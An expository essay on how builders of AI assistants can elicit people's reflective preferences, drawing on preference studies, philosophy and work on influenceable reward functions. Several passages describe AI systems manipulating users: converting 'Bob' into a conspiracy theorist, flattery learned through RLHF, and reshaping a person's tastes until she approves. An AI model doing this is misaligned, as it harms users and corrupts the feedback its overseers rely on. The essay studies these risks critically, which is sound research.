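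In the home and film study, participants could see the attributes, knew to pay attention to how they chose, and reported their weights afterwards. PRISM participants rated abstract qualities before seeing any answers, and they never saw a factuality score. Stated priorities and choices may therefore agree poorly in PRISM because the qualities participants rated differ from those measured in their choices.

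Chen and colleagues find some support for this second explanation, a mismatch of measures. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual, while the count of numbers and capitalised words had almost no relation to perceived factuality. The reader might then be reporting her priority correctly. She wants accuracy and picks the answer that looks more accurate, and length adds to that impression. But if this were the full explanation, people who put factuality first should reward length more than others do. The estimated difference was −0.03 points, with a standard error of 0.36, so there is no sign of such an effect, though a modest one can't be ruled out.

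A third explanation is that preferences depend on the request, so no general statement could match them. The weight on length was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial subjects than in those on free topics, and it rose with the length of the prompt. One person's weight on length varied about as much between conversations as the average weight varied between people. Someone who wants long answers about medicine and short ones about trains may know herself well, but "I like short answers" would still be wrong for some of her questions.

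The evidence from PRISM fits mismatched measures and dependence on context better than a general lack of self-insight, though it rules out none of the three. Each explanation has a different remedy. If the reader doesn't know that length sways her, a builder will learn more from her choices than from what she says she prefers. If the measures are mismatched, the builder should ask about the specific decision, such as how long an answer should be. If her preferences depend on context, the builder should ask separately about each kind of request.

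### Why neither one settles what she would endorse

An experiment on choices under risk supports relying on people's choices over their stated preferences. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 people each made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74 per cent of a new set of choices when given the earlier choices, and 71 per cent when given the instructions. Two choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. Instructions written by a language model did about as well as the choices, which suggests that participants found their preferences hard to put into words. When participants had to pick between an agent given their choices and one given their instructions, they picked the more accurate agent no more often than chance.

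This experiment, like PRISM and LiteraryTaste, measured success against more choices of the same kind. That favours choices as a source of information, because any habit that affects the first set is likely to affect the second, whether or not the person approves of it. The advantage of choices was largest for people who often showed a pattern named after the economist Maurice Allais. Such a person might take a sure $30 over an 80 per cent chance of $45, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $45 to a 25 per cent chance of $30. The second pair divides both probabilities by four, which under standard theory shouldn't change the preference.

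A person who sees the two choices side by side may call one of them a mistake, or may say that certainty is worth a lower average and keep both. If someone wrote "always take the better average" and then broke that rule, the experiment would count their instructions as poor, even if they would still stand by the rule. Ellis and Huang measure how well each source predicts behaviour. That is the right test for an agent that should act as the person would have acted, but it doesn't show which source the person would endorse.

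People's explanations of their choices don't reliably show what they prefer either. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and then explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report 91 per cent of these swaps, and many justified an answer they hadn't chosen. One participant chose between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected one as "specific and accurate" for a claim that the chosen one didn't contain.

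Some of the 91 per cent of choices may still have reflected a preference. The page displayed only one answer, so participants had to remember the other, and some may have noticed the swap without objecting. Some of the explanations described the answer the person had originally picked. But a fluent reason is weak evidence that the person would stand by the choice. Wu also cites experiments in which people's later choices shifted towards a swapped answer they had accepted, so asking for reasons may change a preference as well as record it.

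The reader's choices may reflect an impression of thoroughness that she would discount if she noticed it, and they are also subject to the inconsistency measured by repeated comparisons. Her statement that accuracy matters is sincere, but it doesn't show which of two equally accurate answers she would prefer. If a builder told her that she picks the longer answer two times in three, she might say that length fools her and ask for short answers, or she might say that the long ones often contained something she needed. Both replies would be reasonable, but the first would overrule her choices, while the second would add to her stated priority. PRISM and LiteraryTaste contain no such replies, because nobody showed the participants their own pattern of choices and asked whether they approved of it.

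## Deciding what counts as a reflective preference

Before asking the invented reader whether she approves of her habit of picking long answers, a builder has to decide which conditions would make her reply count as her considered view. Philosophers and economists have proposed several sets of conditions, and the choice among them can change which reply counts.

One choice is enough to show the differences. The reader asks how to renew her passport and is shown two accurate answers. One lists the usual steps in 80 words. The other runs to 300 words because it adds, near the end, some exceptions that apply to about one applicant in ten. She picks the longer one at first glance, although she usually stops reading long answers halfway through.

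### Four accounts and their verdicts

Informed-desire accounts hold that a person really prefers what she would want if she knew more and reasoned better. The economist John Harsanyi defined someone's "true" preferences as those she would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. The philosopher Richard Brandt counted desires as rational if they survive a process in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts vividly to mind.

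A reader who literally had all the facts would need neither answer, so the passport question would be pointless. Peter Railton's version avoids this problem by considering what a fully informed version of the person would want her actual self to want. This adviser knows that the actual reader has never renewed a passport and won't reach the end of a long answer. The adviser also knows whether an exception applies to her. Nine times out of ten none does, and the short answer is then better for her.

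Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account concerns desires about desires. An unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants that craving not to move him to act, so the craving doesn't count as his reflective preference. Similarly, if the reader picked the long answer because length impresses her, and she wishes it didn't, her choice doesn't count. It does count if she picked it because she wanted to know about the exceptions and is happy to be that careful. A pairwise comparison records what she picked but not why, so a builder who follows Frankfurt has to ask about her motive. Critics such as Gary Watson have objected that a desire about a desire is just one more desire. The reader's wish to be less impressed by length might come from a productivity article she read that morning.

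John Rawls developed a third method for questions of justice, but it also works for smaller ones. A person starts with the judgements she trusts most, made calmly and with the facts in view, and looks for a principle that fits them. When the principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever she is less sure of, until they agree. The reader is sure she wants short answers about train times and long ones about medicines. "Short answers are better" doesn't fit both, so she tries "give me the detail when I could lose something by missing it". She could miss a trip if she didn't know about a passport exception, so she should get the long answer.

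The last account leaves the decision to her later self, who has seen the consequences. She will probably be glad she got the short answer if the renewal goes smoothly, but not if the passport office rejects her form because of an exception. Her verdict may also depend on habit, since three months of short answers could make long ones seem tiresome.

| Account | What decides | Verdict on the passport answers |
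|---|---|---|
| Informed desire (Railton) | What a fully informed adviser would want for the actual reader | Short, unless an exception applies to her |
| Second-order endorsement (Frankfurt) | Whether she wants to act on the desire behind her choice | Short if length swayed her, long if she wanted the exceptions |
| Judgement in equilibrium (Rawls) | The principle that fits her firmest judgements | Long |
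| Retrospective endorsement | What she approves of, looking back | Depends on how the renewal went and what she has got used to |

More comparisons would not settle this disagreement, since the accounts differ over which of her judgements should count.

### An ideal self may be too different

David Sobel and Connie Rosati have criticised the informed-desire accounts for asking too much of the ideal self. To compare the lives a person could lead, that self would need to know what living each one is like. Sobel argues that no single point of view could hold all this knowledge, because some experiences depend on not having had others. Someone who has lived in great luxury can't know how a modest treat feels to a person who never has. Rosati adds that this knowledge might change a person's character and concerns so much that the actual person could reasonably ask why the ideal self's wishes should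 decide what is good for her.

Sobel's objection matters less when the choice is between two answers to a question about passports, because the reader can read both in a few minutes. Rosati's still applies in a milder form. If reflection turned the reader into someone who patiently finishes every answer, she might then prefer 300 words, but the person reading tomorrow won't have changed in that way. Railton's adviser can allow for this by choosing for the reader as she is, though that still doesn't give her a reason to defer to the adviser.

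A builder can avoid the problem by idealising less. The actual person can consider only as much information as she can take in, then accept or reject the conclusion herself. But she may keep some errors that a better-informed adviser would have corrected.

### Preference purification

Each of these accounts could also fail because the person has no stable preference for reflection to find. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people construct their preferences while answering. If so, a person may choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet she turned down. The reader's verdict a week later would also be constructed on the spot, and we would need some other reason to consider it better than the first.

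Economists who use choices to measure welfare have the same difficulty. A common response, preference purification, treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructs what the person would have chosen without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. In one experiment they discuss, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had just been given the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

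"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" argues that correcting people's choices for errors to find their true preferences assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, whose preferences would appear if psychology didn't interfere. Its main counterexample is Joe, who takes cake when cake is at the front of the cafeteria counter and fruit when fruit is. SuperReasoner is an imagined version of Joe with the same feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. He knows everything about how cake and fruit would affect his health and enjoyment. If those facts don't determine which is better overall, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whatever is at the front. Removing all of Joe's errors might therefore leave his choices just as dependent on the display.

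*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how well a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Purified preferences can then be defined as those that meet a standard of coherence, without assuming a hidden agent who already holds them. This answers the psychological objection well, but a student could make her valuations of the mug coherent by settling on $3.12, $7.12 or anything in between, so coherence alone doesn't identify what she prefers.

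Some mistakes are easier to identify. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes a mistake if confusing tariffs lead it to pay more for the same energy. If the reader picks the long passport answer because she thinks it is more accurate, a builder can correct her by telling her that the two are equally accurate. If she picks it because it feels thorough, there may be no fact that shows she is wrong. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher who defends a form of purification, also denies that sound reasoning always produces a complete ranking. In their reply to him, *On the Econ within* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

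The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel offer a more cautious rule, which ranks two options only if the person chooses the same one in every condition that should make no difference. Before applying it, an analyst may delete choices the person made when she couldn't attend to or process the information properly. The reader chooses the long answer on sight and the short one a week later, so the rule gives no ranking. If the analyst deletes her choices on sight as too hasty, the rule ranks the short answer higher. Because the deletion decides the outcome, a builder should fix the grounds for deleting choices before seeing which answer they favour.

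### The order of reasons and the choice of guide

Reflection can also reach different conclusions from the same reasons, depending on which comes to mind first. Suppose the reader's preference for the long answer starts at a score gap of 0.7, and she stops thinking once the gap reaches 1 in either direction. Remembering how many long answers she abandoned lowers the gap by 1.8. Remembering that the end of an answer sometimes contained something she needed raises it by 0.8. If she thinks of the abandoned answers first, she stops at −1.1 and picks the short answer 75 per cent of the time. If she thinks of the useful endings first, she stops at 1.5 and picks the long one 82 per cent of the time. If she considered both, she would reach −0.3 in either order, a slight preference for the short answer.

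The builder can partly solve this by having her consider a fixed set of reasons, in random order, before she answers. This removes the effect of stopping early, but the first reason may still influence how she interprets the next. The builder can estimate that effect by comparing people who saw the reasons in different orders. If one person's verdict changes with the order, the builder should record that she has no settled preference.

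Choosing which reasons a person considers gives more influence than choosing their order. A company that pays for every word its model generates would save money if reflection led people to prefer short answers, so it has an incentive to choose reasons that favor them. Even a well-meaning guide can assume in advance what a person should conclude. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal for doctors to choose an unconscious patient's treatment based on the patient's earlier choices. Its proponents recommend interviews in which patients reconsider inconsistent choices, because they assume patients' preferences can be made to fit expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. A patient who prefers to keep an inconsistency then looks like one who hasn't finished correcting it.

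When the statistician Leonard Savage first saw the gambles that produce the Allais pattern, his choices followed the pattern and broke his own axioms. He then guided his own reflection by rewriting the gambles as prizes on 100 numbered lottery tickets. In each pair, both gambles paid the same on 89 of the tickets, so he concluded that those tickets were irrelevant and reversed one of his choices. His layout made the shared prizes easy to ignore. A layout that emphasised that one of the gambles paid out for certain might have led him to keep both choices and doubt the axiom they broke. Savage himself accepted that a person in this position must decide by reflection whether to keep the first impression or follow the theory.

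No guide is neutral, but three safeguards each make it harder to steer the person without anyone noticing. The builder can publish the reasons, ask people who favour each answer to write the case for it, and keep the assistant that will use the result out of the process.

### When reflection makes a judgement worse

Thinking longer can produce better excuses instead of better judgements, like the reasons that people in Wu's experiment gave for answers they had not chosen. It can also lead her to discard a good intuition. She may sense that a long answer comes from someone who understands the subject, without being able to say why. If the process counts only reasons she can put into words, it will ignore that impression and count the easily stated objection that she never finishes long answers.

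Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, favour models of human choice that account for the effort thinking takes. Such models can give more weight to decisions people made after longer deliberation, and estimate what they would choose if they were more thoughtful and informed. Giving these decisions more weight is reasonable when people spent the time working something out. But time alone is a poor measure of how considered a choice is, because people also take longer to choose between options they find nearly equal, and in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, slower participants tended to be less consistent.

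Infante and colleagues give a more general reason for caution. Some psychologists divide the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one. The automatic system evolved first, so we should expect it to produce fairly sensible actions on its own. The reflective system may mostly help when the automatic one gets into difficulty, so there is little reason to assume that it has a full set of preferences of its own.

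During reflection, the reader can see her first choice again and keep it without giving a reason, so nobody has to choose between reflection and intuition in advance. Reflection gives her the chance to notice something she would want to take into account, such as the unfinished answers. If she notices it and still picks the long answer, her choice is a considered one.

### Preferences that the system can change

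A personal assistant may talk to someone for years, and its answers may change what she likes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by letting the system's actions alter the person as well as the world. At each step t, the person is in a state θ_t, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same action can score well from one state and badly from another. The system's best behaviour then depends on whose scores it adds up:

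initial reward = Σ R_θ₀(step t)

real-time reward = Σ R_θₜ(step t)

final reward = Σ R_θ_H(step t)

where H marks the end of the period.

Suppose an assistant serves the reader for ten weeks. At first, she values a week of long answers at 1 and a week of short ones at 0. After two weeks of short answers, her tastes change, and she values short answers at 2 a week and long ones at 0. By her initial tastes, ten weeks of long answers score 10 and ten weeks of short ones score 0. By her tastes in each week, the short answers score 0 for each of the first two weeks and 2 for each of the next eight, for a total of 16, compared with 10 for long ones. By her final tastes, the short answers score 20.

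Whether the switch was good for her depends on why she switched, which the numbers don't measure. She may have discovered that 80 words give her what she needs, or the assistant may have kept telling her that busy, clever people don't need long explanations. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with mathematically identical examples in which changing the story can make the influence seem objectionable or welcome.

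In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first showing is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing is worth 100 to him. Under real-time reward, the total becomes positive at the third step, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. Under final reward, a system that plans only one step ahead will also convert him, because only his preferences after conversion count.

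Builders already use something like both objectives. In ordinary RLHF, people compare answers after reading them, which is close to final reward, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why models learn to flatter. A builder who fits a personal model once and then optimises it for months is using something like initial reward. If the person is a therapy client who at first approves of an unhealthy way of thinking, the assistant may keep encouraging it after he would have begun to doubt it. Refitting the model may not help, because by then he may sincerely want that encouragement to continue.

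Optimizing for someone's initial reward can also lead a system to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his assistant can motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it, but an assistant that serves his original ambition would keep him writing.

One of their alternatives, ParetoUD, allows a system to act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as having no system, in every state they could reach. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for any state without making it worse for another. This protects each version of the person, but for Bob the only policy that passes is to do nothing. For the reader, though, a short answer that she can expand with one click might satisfy both her earlier and later tastes, provided that neither version of her minds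 the click.

### Endorsement judged from the final state

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that a system should be judged by the whole course of its interaction with a person, τ, as that person sees it at the end. Their condition for reflective endorsement is

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where θ_T is the person's final preference state, D measures how dissatisfied she is with what happened when she looks back from that state, and ε is the most dissatisfaction allowed. She is dissatisfied to the extent that she would have preferred some readily available alternative.

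The condition is appealing because people often learn what matters to them by living with a decision. But a manipulator can meet it without improving anything, by changing θ_T until the person approves, as the converted Bob does.

In addition to this condition, Kanwal and Tran limit the system's influence on the person's preferences. At each moment, they measure the distance between her expected preferences with the system and those she would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor. They limit both the largest distance at any moment and the sum of the distances over time. Another condition forbids the system from increasing errors in the factual beliefs that shape her preferences.

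These limits would stop the crudest manipulation but allow other kinds of influence. The distance is measured between averages over everything that might happen, so it would be zero for a system that was equally likely to push the reader's taste for length up by 1 or down by 1. A shift of only 0.2 in her score gap, from 0.1 to −0.1, would also reverse which answer best-of-n selection shows her every time. And the rule about beliefs covers only factual errors, so an assistant could change her taste without telling her anything false, by praising her whenever she chose a short answer.

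The conditions also limit how much a person changes, though we often object to how she was changed. A good argument might change someone's mind completely, and she could be grateful for it. A builder could therefore ask the reader at the start which kinds of influence she accepts. She might say, "Tell me when I keep leaving answers unfinished, but don't flatter me." Her later approval would then count only if the system had kept to those terms. This gives her some control in advance over how the system influences her, without binding her to her original tastes.

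### Preferences as the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should not aim at people's preferences, even those they hold on reflection. In their view, a preference only orders two options and leaves out why one is better. The reasons matter when a system has to generalise. If the reader prefers the long passport answer because of the exceptions, she will probably want the exceptions about visas too, but if she prefers it because it looks thorough, a long answer about visas without any exceptions will do just as well.

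One account divides a decision into three stages. A person evaluates each option by several standards, such as thoroughness and directness, then weighs these against each other where she can, and then acts on the result. Sometimes the weighing fails, and she neither prefers one option nor finds them equally good. If the long and short passport answers were exactly tied, adding one useful line to the short one would make her prefer it, but if she can't compare them, the extra line may make no difference. Giving each option a single score can't represent this, because either one score is higher, which implies a preference, or the scores are equal, which implies a tie.

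They accept informed preferences as a partial solution. If someone changes her mind because she has learned something, a system can aim at what she would want if she knew it already. But people also change by drifting, by adapting to oppressive or addictive surroundings, or by deciding to become different, as when someone practises an art to learn to appreciate it. In those cases, the later preference need not be better informed than the earlier one, and the person has no obvious reason to favour either on reflection.

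They propose instead aligning a system to the standard that suits its role, which for a general assistant is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't claim to know which option is best when a choice is hard, lets the person's values grow, avoids manipulating her and refuses to harm others for her. They argue that much existing training already works this way, since raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether it serves their own lives. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this argument and adds that training fixes its target when the data are collected, while the user and the world keep changing.

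The argument has less force for the reader's choice than it first seems to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow a single score in narrow settings where people are willing to trade their values off, such as correctness against verbosity. They also say that an assistant still has to learn what each user prefers. The ideal of a good assistant doesn't determine whether this reader should get 80 words or 300. A good assistant would find out what she wants, and would also care whether she stands by it on reflection, because her values can take priority over her immediate requests.

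The argument does limit how a builder may use a personal model. The model can help choose the length and style of an answer, but it should not decide whether to include a safety warning or try to change the reader's mind, because role standards should settle those questions whatever she prefers.

### A working definition

A builder needs a definition that someone can carry out and someone else can criticise. The following one is modest enough to apply to real people:

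For a given kind of request, a person's reflective preference between two answers is the choice she makes after reading both in full, considering a fixed set of true information and reasons for each side, and waiting a stated time since her first choice. The result doesn't count if she rejects it when she sees it stated in plain words. She may also conclude that neither answer is better, or that she can't compare them.

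The definition is incomplete until the builder fills in its four parts. For the reader's passport question, they might look like this:

| Part | What the builder specifies |
|---|---|
| Procedure | A fixed script shows both answers, then all the reasons in random order. She chooses, says why if she can, and sees her first choice again before confirming. The assistant that will use the result takes no part. |
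| Information | The two answers are equally accurate. She finished 5 of her last 20 long answers. In 2 of the 15 she left, the unread part contained something she later needed. |
| Delay | One week after her first choice, with a second judgement at a different time of day. |
| Right to reject | She reads "You prefer short answers to questions about paperwork" and can accept it, change it, reject it or withdraw it later. |

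The information is about her own reading, so it can correct her memory without her having to become an expert on passports. It also includes a fact on each side. A builder who reported only the 15 unfinished answers would be steering her, even though the report was true.

The second judgement is needed because a delay does not guarantee a calmer or more typical state of mind. In a field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, which Infante and colleagues discuss, workers chose free snacks that would arrive a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks. If the reader judges the passport answers differently on a quiet Sunday and a busy Monday, her preference depends on how much time she has, and the builder should record that.

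The right to reject creates a problem, because a rejection can be as hasty as any other choice. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If she can cancel the arrangement immediately, it is useless against the cravings it was meant for, but if she can never cancel it, an earlier version of herself controls her. For commitments like Alice's, a person could agree in advance that a cancellation takes effect after a day. Hastily rejecting a preference about the length of answers does little harm, so that rejection should take effect at once.

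If the reader rejects the result, the builder has no reflective preference to use for that kind of request. The system should then follow what she asks for directly, or the pooled model if she asks for nothing. It should not keep repeating the exercise until she gives the expected reply. If she accepts the result, the builder should store the preference with the procedure and the date. A later judgement under the same procedure can replace it. But if the assistant has mostly shown her short answers since then, she should see the earlier judgement and her reasons for it before she confirms the new one.

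## Eliciting considered answers

Showing a person the same pair again after a delay is the least time-consuming way to elicit a reflective preference. Asking for reasons takes a little longer, showing people where their choices conflict takes several minutes, and a guided dialogue can take a quarter of an hour or more. The longer procedures give people more to think about, but they also give the builder more chances to influence the answer.

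### Asking again and asking why

A delay lets a first impression fade, but it doesn't give the person anything new to consider. Answers also change after a delay for reasons unrelated to reflection. The invented reader's preference is so mild that she would change 44 per cent of her choices without reflecting, compared with 56 per cent if reflection reversed her preference. A builder who only counts changed answers will barely notice the difference. A reversal is much clearer in the share of long answers she chooses, which falls from 67 to 33 per cent.

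Asking "What made you pick this one?" can reveal a quality that the model's features miss, such as citations. The person may also notice that she can't say why she prefers an answer. But in Wu's experiment with swapped answers, people readily justified choices they had never made. A builder can reduce this problem by asking for one reason in favour of each answer before the person chooses, when she has no decision to defend.

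### Showing people their own inconsistencies

People can also review their conflicting choices and decide what to do about them. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Participants first saw six rules of consistent choice, with coloured circles standing for lotteries. One rule, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, says that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from A and B. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose for them or choose for themselves. The decision mattered because the experimenters might pay them according to a rule they had adopted.

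Participants then faced 33 choices between lotteries, many of which tempted them to break a rule. For example, someone might pick a 20 per cent chance of $10 over both a 40 per cent chance of $6 and a 20 per cent chance of $7, but switch to the $6 lottery when the $7 one was not on offer. Finally, they saw each conflict on a single screen, with the rule next to their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

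About 85 per cent of participants adopted each rule, but those who adopted a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, about as often as those who did not (24 per cent). When participants saw that their choices conflicted with a rule they had adopted, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of cases, dropped the rule in 13 per cent and left the conflict in place in 37 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards.

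Participants might instead have done what they thought the experimenters wanted. To limit this, Nielsen and Rehbeck worded the screen neutrally and did not suggest a direction for the change. They also included the opposite of each rule in the same format, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer C to A". Only about 10 per cent of participants adopted these, so most were not simply agreeing with whatever they read.

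Some of the revisions may still have come from compliance or confusion. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and counted 124 cases in which people broke an opposite rule they had adopted. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 25 of these cases (20 per cent) and dropped the rule in 44 (35 per cent). The few people who adopted such odd rules were probably more compliant or confused than the rest, so the 20 per cent figure is likely to overstate the problem for everyone else.

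The results also depend on the rule. When Bayle and colleagues analysed the six rules separately, people revised their choices towards the standard rule significantly more often than towards its opposite for only two of them, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity (someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C). With the original statistical method, the difference is also significant for a third rule. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online experiment, people changed 31 per cent of the conflicting choices to fit independence, the axiom that the Allais pattern breaks, and the same share to fit its opposite. Savage's decision to correct his choices may therefore not be typical.

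Each opposite rule had so few cases that a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Bayle and colleagues also ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people and found the original pattern again, with smaller effects. They suggest that people may not recognise violations of more complicated rules even when someone points them out.

A builder should therefore show people conflicts they can understand at a glance, such as "You picked the long answer to this question on Tuesday and the short one today", rather than conflicts between two fitted weights. People must also be able to leave a conflict in place, since they may have had more time on Tuesday and think both choices were right.

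People don't necessarily think carefully before they revise, either. In the online experiment, people who scored lower on a test of resisting obvious but wrong answers were more likely to revise in favour of the axiom, and those who did so revised quickly. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that the speed could indicate a strong preference, but people who gave in without thinking would also be quick.

### Interviews by a language model

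In generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model interviews the person. It can ask open-ended or yes-or-no questions, or invent cases for the person to judge. For example, it might ask the reader what she does when she reaches the middle of a long answer, and then whether she does the same when the subject is medicine. A language model then uses the transcript to predict what the person would want in new cases.

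An interview need not involve any reflection, though. If she says she wants accuracy and the model asks what else she wants, the builder gets a longer list of stated priorities. To get a considered answer, the model has to give her something that might change her mind.

### Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) developed Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA), a dialogue that tries to elicit considered answers. It learns what one person means by a value, such as respect, and uses that meaning to judge an agent's behaviour. In the main example, four agents share a 6-by-6 grid, and each owns an orchard in one quarter. The person watches recordings of one agent, which may pick apples, collect garbage or wander into its neighbours' orchards.

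The system represents each recording in a large pool as a list of numbers. K-means clustering then groups similar recordings, and the system shows the person the recording nearest the centre of each group. This gives a varied set of examples before the system knows anything about the person. For each recording shown, the person writes one to three sentences on whether the agent acts respectfully and why.

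A language model reads these explanations, guesses which features the person is using and lists others to consider. The person replies to both, and can explain the first recordings again if they change their mind. In an example from *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier account of the method, the model guesses that the person cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard, then asks whether it also matters if the agent picks up garbage or steals apples.

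The conversation itself then becomes the personal preference model, with no training. A language model receives a description of the grid, the whole conversation and a new recording written out as text, with letters for agents, apples and garbage. It gives a probability to the labels "respectful" and "disrespectful". To choose the next question, the system looks for the recording with the highest uncertainty:

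U = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.90, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.02. The person explains the recording with the highest uncertainty, and the system adds the explanation to the conversation. They repeat this until the highest uncertainty falls below a threshold.

The finished model gives a reward of 1 if "respectful" is the more probable label and 0 otherwise. It therefore can't rank two recordings that it labels "respectful", although a builder could use the probability itself as a score.

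### Two studies with 30 participants

Blair and colleagues tested IRDA on respectful behaviour with 21 people from the University of Waterloo. Another nine people judged dilemmas from the Moral Machine, in which a self-driving car must stay on course or swerve, and each option harms different people or animals. To save time, the researchers let participants go back over the first examples only once and limited the system to one round of questions about uncertain cases. After the dialogue, each participant labelled 50 scenarios. The researchers used 30 of these to train ordinary neural networks for comparison and the other 20 to test every method.

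The main baseline gave a language model the person's examples and explanations without the reflective part of the dialogue, so it also tests asking for reasons alone. The table shows balanced accuracy for respectful behaviour and ordinary accuracy for the dilemmas. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on respectful cases and the accuracy on disrespectful cases, so always giving the same label scores 50 per cent.

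| Method | Examples per person | Respectful behaviour | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRDA | 4 for respect, 6 for dilemmas | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations without reflection | 4 for respect, 6 for dilemmas | 59% | 53% |
| Individual network, numerical input | 30 | 59% | 79% |
| Pooled network, numerical input | 30 | 48% | 77% |
| Individual network, images | 30 | – | 67% |
| Pooled network, images | 30 | – | 77% |

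IRDA beat the baseline by 9 points for respectful behaviour (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 13) and by 12 points for the dilemmas (interval 4 to 27, p = 0.05). The dilemma result is much less certain because it comes from nine people with 20 test cases each.

IRDA did worse on the dilemmas than every network trained on 30 labels per person. Blair and colleagues conclude that the method is most useful when people disagree and each person has given few examples. Participants disagreed more about respect than about the dilemmas (Fleiss' kappa of 0.34 versus 0.46). Together, they used 12 different features to judge respect. One person relied on a single feature, three people used seven each, and only one pair of participants used the same set.

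Blair and colleagues also take the pooled network's 48 per cent as evidence that people's ideas of respect differ too much to combine. But a kappa of 0.34 means that people agreed more than they would by chance, so a network that had learned the majority view should have scored above 50 per cent. The network may have had too few cases to learn from, because everyone labelled the same 50 scenarios and its 630 training labels therefore covered at most 50 different ones.

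IRDA needs few examples, but it takes a lot of time. The dialogue about dilemmas lasted 18 minutes on average and gave 65 per cent accuracy, while labelling 30 scenarios took about seven minutes and gave 79 per cent. For respectful behaviour, IRDA beat a network trained on 30 labels, but participants could have labelled almost 60 scenarios in the 16 minutes that the dialogue took. The study didn't test networks with that many labels, and it didn't train an agent with any of the reward models.

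### Reflection or more text?

The comparison with the baseline doesn't isolate the effect of reflection. Blair and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the baseline used only what participants had written before they responded to the model's suggestions. IRDA therefore had more text about each person, which would help it predict their labels even if nobody had reflected. In the 2025 account, the baseline also used questions about uncertain cases but still lacked the reflective exchange.

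The timing of the labels also favours IRDA. Participants labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue, so if the dialogue changed their views, the baseline had to predict the new views from explanations given earlier. IRDA would also score higher if participants adopted features it had suggested, because those suggestions were in its transcript, but that gain would come from steering participants rather than understanding them better.

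The interviews suggest that some participants did reconsider. Blair and colleagues cite five people whose definition of respect changed or became clearer in response to the system's suggestions. In the study of dilemmas, the gain was at least as large, even though only one of the nine participants chose to go back over the first examples. Blair and colleagues infer that reflection also helps people express views they already hold, but the extra text would explain the gain equally well.

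A better test would randomly assign half the participants to a dialogue of the same length in which they explain more examples, without guesses or suggestions from the model. If IRDA still did better, the amount of text couldn't be the reason. All participants should also label some scenarios before the dialogue. If the reflective transcript predicts those earlier labels better too, the dialogue helped people express what they already thought. If it predicts only the later labels better, their views changed, and the builder still has to find out whether they endorse the change.

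### Conforming to a model is not reflection

A builder can improve how well a preference model fits people's answers without making the answers any more considered, so a good fit doesn't show that a procedure elicits considered answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make people's answers match an assumed model. Participants compared short stretches of a delivery vehicle's route through a grid, where each move subtracted 1 point, a coin added 1 and reaching the destination added 50.

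One model assumes people prefer the stretch with the higher total so far, called its partial return. Another assumes they prefer the stretch with less regret, which is the number of points lost compared with the best possible route. Suppose the destination is five moves away. In three moves, vehicle A picks up a coin and ends up six moves from the destination, while vehicle B drives straight towards the destination and ends up two moves away. A has −2 points and B has −3, so the first model predicts that people prefer A. But A can now finish with at most 42 points and B with 45, so the second model predicts that they prefer B.

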